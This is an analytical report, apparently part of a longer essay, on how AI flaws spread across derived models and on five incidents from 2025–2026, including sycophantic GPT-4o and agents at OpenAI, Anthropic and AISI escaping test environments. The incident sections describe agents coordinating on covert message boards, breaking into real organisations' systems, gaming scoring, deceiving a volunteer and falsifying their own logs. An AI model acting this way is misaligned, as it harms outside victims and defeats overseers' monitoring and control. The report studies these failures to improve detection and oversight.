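Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is reliable. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, though Tang and colleagues did observe it under full fine-tuning in a small model. The effect also depended on the student's instructions. In one test, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none. The original model's rate was 9 percent.

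After a failure, a developer might train a replacement on the old model's outputs, leaving out the bad answers. If subliminal learning extends to accidental flaws, a replacement with the same base model could inherit the flaw anyway. The size of this risk is unknown because most subliminal learning experiments concern harmless preferences. The effect also depends on instructions, so a test with the wrong instructions could miss it.

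### The trade-off between variety and transferable lessons

When derived models diverge from their parent, a single trigger is less likely to make all of them fail, but a lesson from one is also less likely to apply to the others. Suppose each derived model independently keeps a flaw of its parent with probability s. Once investigators find the flaw in the parent, testers must check an average of about 1/s derived models to find each one that needs correcting.

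| Probability s that a derived model keeps the flaw | Chance that three derived models all have it | Models tested for each flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |

With s at 0.1, a mass failure from this flaw is unlikely, but nine out of ten tests find nothing to correct. Companies may reasonably accept these unproductive tests in exchange for smaller accidents. They may also be tempted to skip testing, which would leave the flaw in the models that have it. Fine-tuning can also add new flaws, and the operators of other models may learn little from those.

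The value of s would vary from flaw to flaw. Weaknesses in a base model seem to survive fine-tuning fairly often, while the side effects of fine-tuning are much harder to predict. Models that learn from the same data or teacher may also keep or lose a flaw together, which would make joint failures more likely than the table shows.

### One flaw and three derived models

A correction can miss the models that have the flaw it is meant to fix. Suppose a base model misreads numbers written in the European style, where a comma is the decimal mark and "1,500 mg" on a prescription may mean one and a half milligrams. It reads such numbers as thousands in 20 percent of the documents that contain them. A pharmacy, an accounting firm and a customs broker each fine-tune this model. The pharmacy's training leaves the flaw unchanged. The accounting firm trains on European invoices, which happens to remove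 the flaw. The customs broker's training removes it in sentences but makes it worse in tables.

| Model | Errors when the number is in a sentence | Errors when it is in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Original base | 20% | 20% |
| Pharmacy | 20% | 20% |
| Accounting firm | 0% | 0% |
| Customs broker | 0% | 40% |
| Corrected base | 0% | 0% |

Each company runs 10,000 copies, and a supplier sends all of them a document with such a number. If all three companies used the base model, about 6,000 copies would misread the number. With the companies' own versions, about 2,000 copies, all at the pharmacy, misread it if it is in a sentence. If it is in a table, the total is 6,000 again, because the broker's copies make twice as many mistakes as the base model would. The variety among the models therefore reduces the total number of errors only when the number is in a sentence.

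Suppose a customer of the base model reports an error in a sentence. The developer corrects the base, and 3,000 test runs produce no errors. Everyone who uses the base directly gets the new version, but the three companies' models are still built on the old one. If the companies never reported which base they used, the developer may not know to warn them.

Even if the developer sends a warning with its test case, a company may miss the flaw. The pharmacy sees errors in about a fifth of its runs and knows it has a problem. The accounting firm sees none and is right to carry on. The broker also sees none and wrongly concludes that its model is safe. The test case puts the number in a sentence, and the broker would find the flaw only by putting the same number in a table.

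The pharmacy could fine-tune the corrected base model on its own data. It would then have to repeat its tests, because the new training might bring the flaw back or cause other problems. Training the new model on the old one's correct answers to save work would also be risky, because subliminal learning might pass on the flaw.

A developer might instead distribute a correction that works on models derived from its own. *TRACE* (2026) proposes this for restoring lost safety training. The developer makes one set of weight changes, or patch, for each base model and adds it to every customer's fine-tuned version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that people download from public sites. Both methods are meant to restore safe behaviour, so they might not help with misread numbers. Each company would still need to test its patched model, because the same patch could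 have different effects on different weights.

The simplest correction for this flaw would be a small program that converts European numbers to a standard form before any model reads them. It would protect all three companies' copies regardless of their weights, provided each company installed it and the program could tell which documents use the European format. Many flaws in language models can't be corrected this simply, and each company would have to correct and test its own version for those.

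## Whether recent AI failures were local or simultaneous, and how fast they were repaired

A failure cannot be corrected until somebody notices it, and laboratory experiments cannot show how long that takes in practice. Five failures between April 2025 and July 2026 give some idea, because the organisations responsible published dates and, in most cases, counts. Two of them, a ChatGPT update and a stoppage of driverless taxis, affected the public directly. In the other three, AI agents in security tests acted against people or organisations outside the test.

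### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early reactions over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

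About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release exposed all of them to the flaw within two days. Each user's conversation triggered the flaw separately, with no single outside event setting it off. But the fault was so common, and there were so many conversations, that OpenAI had no more time to react than it would have had with a shared trigger. OpenAI's account does not include the share of conversations that went wrong.

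OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked good in separate tests but did harm together. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, as a staged release requires, and they liked it. Because the trial measured approval, which flattery wins, a larger trial of the same kind would probably have been just as misleading. Wentworth's worry that training on human ratings favours faults which look like good work applied to the test as well as the training. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because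 users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. Outsiders could do little to investigate because only people inside OpenAI could see the training records, though a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback.

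OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said it would announce small updates and might let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI had removed the flaw by going back to an earlier version before it fully understood the cause, as Airbus did with the A320.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

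On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check from the company before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the Saturday power cut. The power cut also caused a sudden rise in these requests, which piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

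A backlog can build quickly. Suppose a company can answer 100 requests an hour from its cars and normally receives 60, so no car waits long. If requests rise to 300 an hour, the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After three hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait six hours.

This is the clearest shared trigger among the five cases, but the fleet could fail without any car doing anything unusual. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well. The coupling factor was the limited capacity to answer requests, which every car shared. AI agents that ask a person for approval when they are unsure could fail in the same way, because an event that makes one agent unsure may make thousands unsure at once.

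The failure rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings without also knowing how many times a car stalled. The figure also comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how people judge its cars. On 2 March 2026, ten weeks after the power cut, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on how the fleet had performed, how it had affected traffic and safety, and how to prevent a repeat.

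To deal with the immediate problem, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It paused the service and resumed it the next afternoon (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*). Three days after the power cut, it announced a software update for the whole fleet (Bloomberg, 2025, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*). The update would give cars more information about regional power cuts. Because the cars share software, Waymo could correct all of them within weeks, although only another large power cut will fully test the correction.

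### Anthropic's unnoticed failures

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs where a model could have reached the internet, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so there were three victims. The earliest incident dated from April.

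The models were doing exercises that involved breaking into a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

The shared flaw was therefore in the test environment, where three different Claude models failed. Correcting one model's weights would have left the other two exposed to the same mistake.

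Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about 1 in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk. Most of the runs may have given the model little reason to look outside the test. If only 600 runs resembled those six, the rate in that situation would be 1 in 100. A single bad run could also affect many outsiders. In one of the six, software that the model had released ran on 15 real computers in about an hour.

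These failures came one at a time over as much as three months, as learning from accidents requires. But Anthropic and Irregular were not checking the logs closely enough to notice the first, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Once Anthropic looked, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and, because it had kept the transcripts, had identified all three incidents by the next.

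The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a reason for cautious optimism but warns that the comparison was not controlled. Each model worked on a different exercise, so the difference in behavior could come from the exercises rather than the models.

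On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims it could reach, and it published its account three days later. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check suppliers more strictly, and was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to every transcript.

### How the Hugging Face attack developed

The attack that prompted Anthropic's review had a much longer history inside OpenAI. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

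| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared internal service | Nobody intervened |
| Late May | Agents used the notes as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the later incident leaders did not know its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
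| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it, removed their access and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the breach |

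Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found login details for Hugging Face among files that its agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 joined the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. That is 58 percent of the agents on the board, but only 3.5 percent of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000.

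Messages between agents helped the failure to spread. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents objected and left. R, the average number of agents that each agent recruited, would be hard to calculate because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and many of them found the board on their own.

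A shared difficulty also gave many agents the same reason to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Better isolation would have prevented the agents from pooling their work, but many would still have been stuck and looking for a way to cheat.

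About 95 percent of the participants were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. The failure also spread to a third model on 19 July, when agents running it found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed what they left.

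### Why the first repair did not last

In early July, OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found, withdrew the agents' access and rebuilt the damaged service. Agents found another way to the internet and built a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. The Comets flew for 16 days between BOAC's mistaken correction and the second crash. In both cases, people corrected a plausible fault and resumed operations while a more important cause remained.

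By then, part of the cause here may have been in the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the internal model while agents could use the first message board. It later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. If training had rewarded this behaviour, rebuilding a server could not remove it.

The repair after 19 July went much further. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On 29 July it found another version from the family still in light use. Finding all the copies had taken OpenAI ten days, even though it kept every one on its own systems.

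OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about this behaviour.

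### What outside investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, beginning on 29 July. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

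The repeat visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, then a much fuller set after the investigators pointed out the gaps. To check the new set, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the main board.

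With this evidence, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test before the attack began. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. They were instead trying to find out how the scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's scoring did not check for cheating, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

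The investigators could not judge whether OpenAI's correction would work. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, OpenAI's response, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report on the missed warnings only because OpenAI itself described them.

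They also could not rerun the failure on an exact copy of the model, which is supposedly a major advantage of investigating AI. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model for safety, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The weights still exist, so someone could run the experiment later in a secure setting.

The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that the copies overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. They saw no sign that the copies were lying but could not rule it out. A shared flaw could therefore affect both a failure and its investigation, although the main attacker in this case was a different model.

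In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also made the record of their own actions inaccurate. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind and no sign that agents had rewritten the main record. A crash can destroy an aircraft's flight recorder, but AI agents can also falsify their records, so investigators need logs that the agents cannot access.

OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about wording and what to leave out.

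The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued for a more thorough investigation, which would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned correction addresses the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### Ten of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents began taking unauthorised actions during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer on a public software project, who refused to cooperate. AISI found no evidence that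 the agents caused real harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The failures were concentrated in one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

Even with Mythos 5, about four runs in five stayed within the test. This is evidence that copies of one model can behave differently on similar tasks, though AISI used two versions of the challenge and did not set up every run identically. The five other models stayed within the test in all 44 of their runs. By the rule of three, that rules out only failure rates above about 7 percent, even if the runs were independent and the models equally safe.

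The nine bad runs by Mythos 5 were not independent failures. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and some later agents found and reused what it left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single long effort by one agent.

The activity began on 25 July, and a security alert revealed it on the morning of 28 July. AISI ended every run within about an hour of the alert. It attributes the behaviour to a combination of causes: it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, it had not told the agents what they must not do online, and faulty instructions had made some agents believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor agents while they work, check that each task has a permitted solution,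 and arrange a review by METR.

### Whether later incidents repeated earlier causes

The three security incidents had several causes in common. In each, testers had switched off protections that the public versions of the models have, and nobody was watching the agents closely enough to intervene in time. Many agents were also stuck. OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible, and some of AISI's agents believed their tasks were impossible. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack.

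The incidents differed in how the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's agents broke through its controls, Anthropic's had access by mistake, and AISI gave its agents access on purpose. Fixing one company's controls would therefore not have helped the other two organisations. All three could still apply the broader lesson that a powerful agent without its usual protections needs containment and live monitoring, even when its task is fictional.

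It would be unfair to say that Anthropic and AISI ignored this lesson, because Anthropic's incidents began in April, before the others had come to light, and AISI's began only four days after OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI did not publish its full analysis until 26 August. But AISI does admit that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. As with the changed aircraft, it relied on an old approval for something that no longer behaved the same way.

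OpenAI did repeat a cause within its own organisation, since agents resumed almost the same behaviour days after the July repair. The 2026 case also somewhat resembles the GPT-4o case, in which the people deciding on the release knew that testers had doubts and overruled them. A team saw agents behaving strangely in May 2026, but the people handling the July outage did not understand what that behaviour meant. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run.

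The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic went much better. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found three incidents of its own, and AISI is now checking its past tests. Others could benefit from the disclosure without needing to know exactly how the attack on Hugging Face had worked, because it was enough to know that agents might have left their test environments and that investigators could use old logs to find out whether they had.

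### Detection took longer than containment

The organisations usually stopped a failure quickly once they recognised it. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the GPT-4o problem and two more to replace the model. AISI's agents were active for up to three days before the alert, and AISI stopped them about an hour after it. Anthropic began its review at least 12 weeks after the earliest incident and stopped the tests on the review's first day. OpenAI's agents left their first note 68 days before the alert that finally led it to stop the tests.

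The earlier calculation of failures during a repair assumed that someone notices the first failure immediately. At Anthropic, almost all the delay came before anyone noticed. A weekly check of the logs might have prevented most of the harm, while a faster way to stop the tests would have prevented almost none. CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, was obvious immediately because it crashed computers.

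Small failures gave warning before the larger ones, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a warning was usable only if somebody saw it, understood it and had the authority to act. Anthropic did not see its warning. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and again in June but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Christiano feared that a society good at stopping small failures would get no larger warning, but in these cases people let the systems keep running.

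One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It is more likely to be the last if future agents leave less obvious evidence than these did. Unusual activity involving login credentials triggered the alert on 19 July, and agents that avoided such activity might have gone undetected for longer.

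### Which failures get into the record

These five cases are known because someone noticed them, an organisation disclosed them, and people could still investigate afterwards, so they are not a random sample of AI failures.

Failures that affect many copies at once are easier to notice than separate ones. Suppose a year has 100 separate failures and 10 simultaneous ones, and people notice 10% of the separate failures and 90% of the simultaneous ones. The record will contain 10 separate failures and 9 simultaneous ones, so the two kinds will look about equally common even though separate failures are ten times as frequent. Anthropic's six runs would probably still be missing from the record if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident first.

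Security tests are also overrepresented, because Anthropic and AISI could review complete transcripts, while many businesses that use AI agents keep logs for only a few weeks or not at all. But the high rates in these tests may exaggerate the danger of ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when it ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

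Companies choose much of what they disclose. A company might hide a failure to protect its reputation, or publicise one because it makes its models look powerful. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected the 2026 incidents were a publicity stunt. Evidence from Hugging Face, AISI and METR makes it hard to believe that the incidents were staged, but it does not show what companies have not disclosed.

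Public databases inherit these gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains an AI incident monitor. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary that describes the breaches of all three organisations together. Counting entries would give one incident, counting victims would give three, and counting runs would give six.

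The most serious omission from the record is failures that nobody could recover from. A failure that destroyed the organisation responsible and its logs might leave a record of the damage but not the cause, and one that killed everyone would leave no record at all. The absence of such failures from the record is therefore very weak evidence that they are unlikely. The five cases show that separate failures, shared triggers and spread between copies all occur in real systems, but not how often.

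### The five cases compared

Times in the table run from the first known failure to its recognition, and then from recognition to containment.

| Case | Shared flaw and trigger | Share that failed | Recognition, then containment | Investigators | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training that favoured flattery; ordinary conversations | All users received the flawed version; share of bad answers unknown | 3 days, then 2 days | OpenAI | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a release |
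| Waymo, December 2025 | Limited capacity to answer cars' requests; a power cut | Unknown | Same day; service resumed the next afternoon | Waymo; city supervisors held a hearing | Fleet-wide update on power cuts |
| Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Test environment wrongly connected to the internet; separate exercises | 6 of 141,006 runs | At least 12 weeks, then the same day | Anthropic and Irregular; METR review under discussion | Continuous monitoring; stricter checks on suppliers |
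| Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | Tendency to cheat, with weak isolation; unsolved tasks and messages from other agents | About 700 of 1,200 on the message board, out of tens of thousands | Staff saw signs within weeks, but OpenAI stopped the tests only after 68 days; the last model version took 10 more | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research | Stronger isolation; monitoring of reasoning; clearer power to stop runs |
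| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet access without safety filters; a hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions | 10 of 122 runs | Up to 3 days, then about an hour | AISI; METR review planned | Restricted internet access; live monitoring; checks that tasks have a permitted solution |
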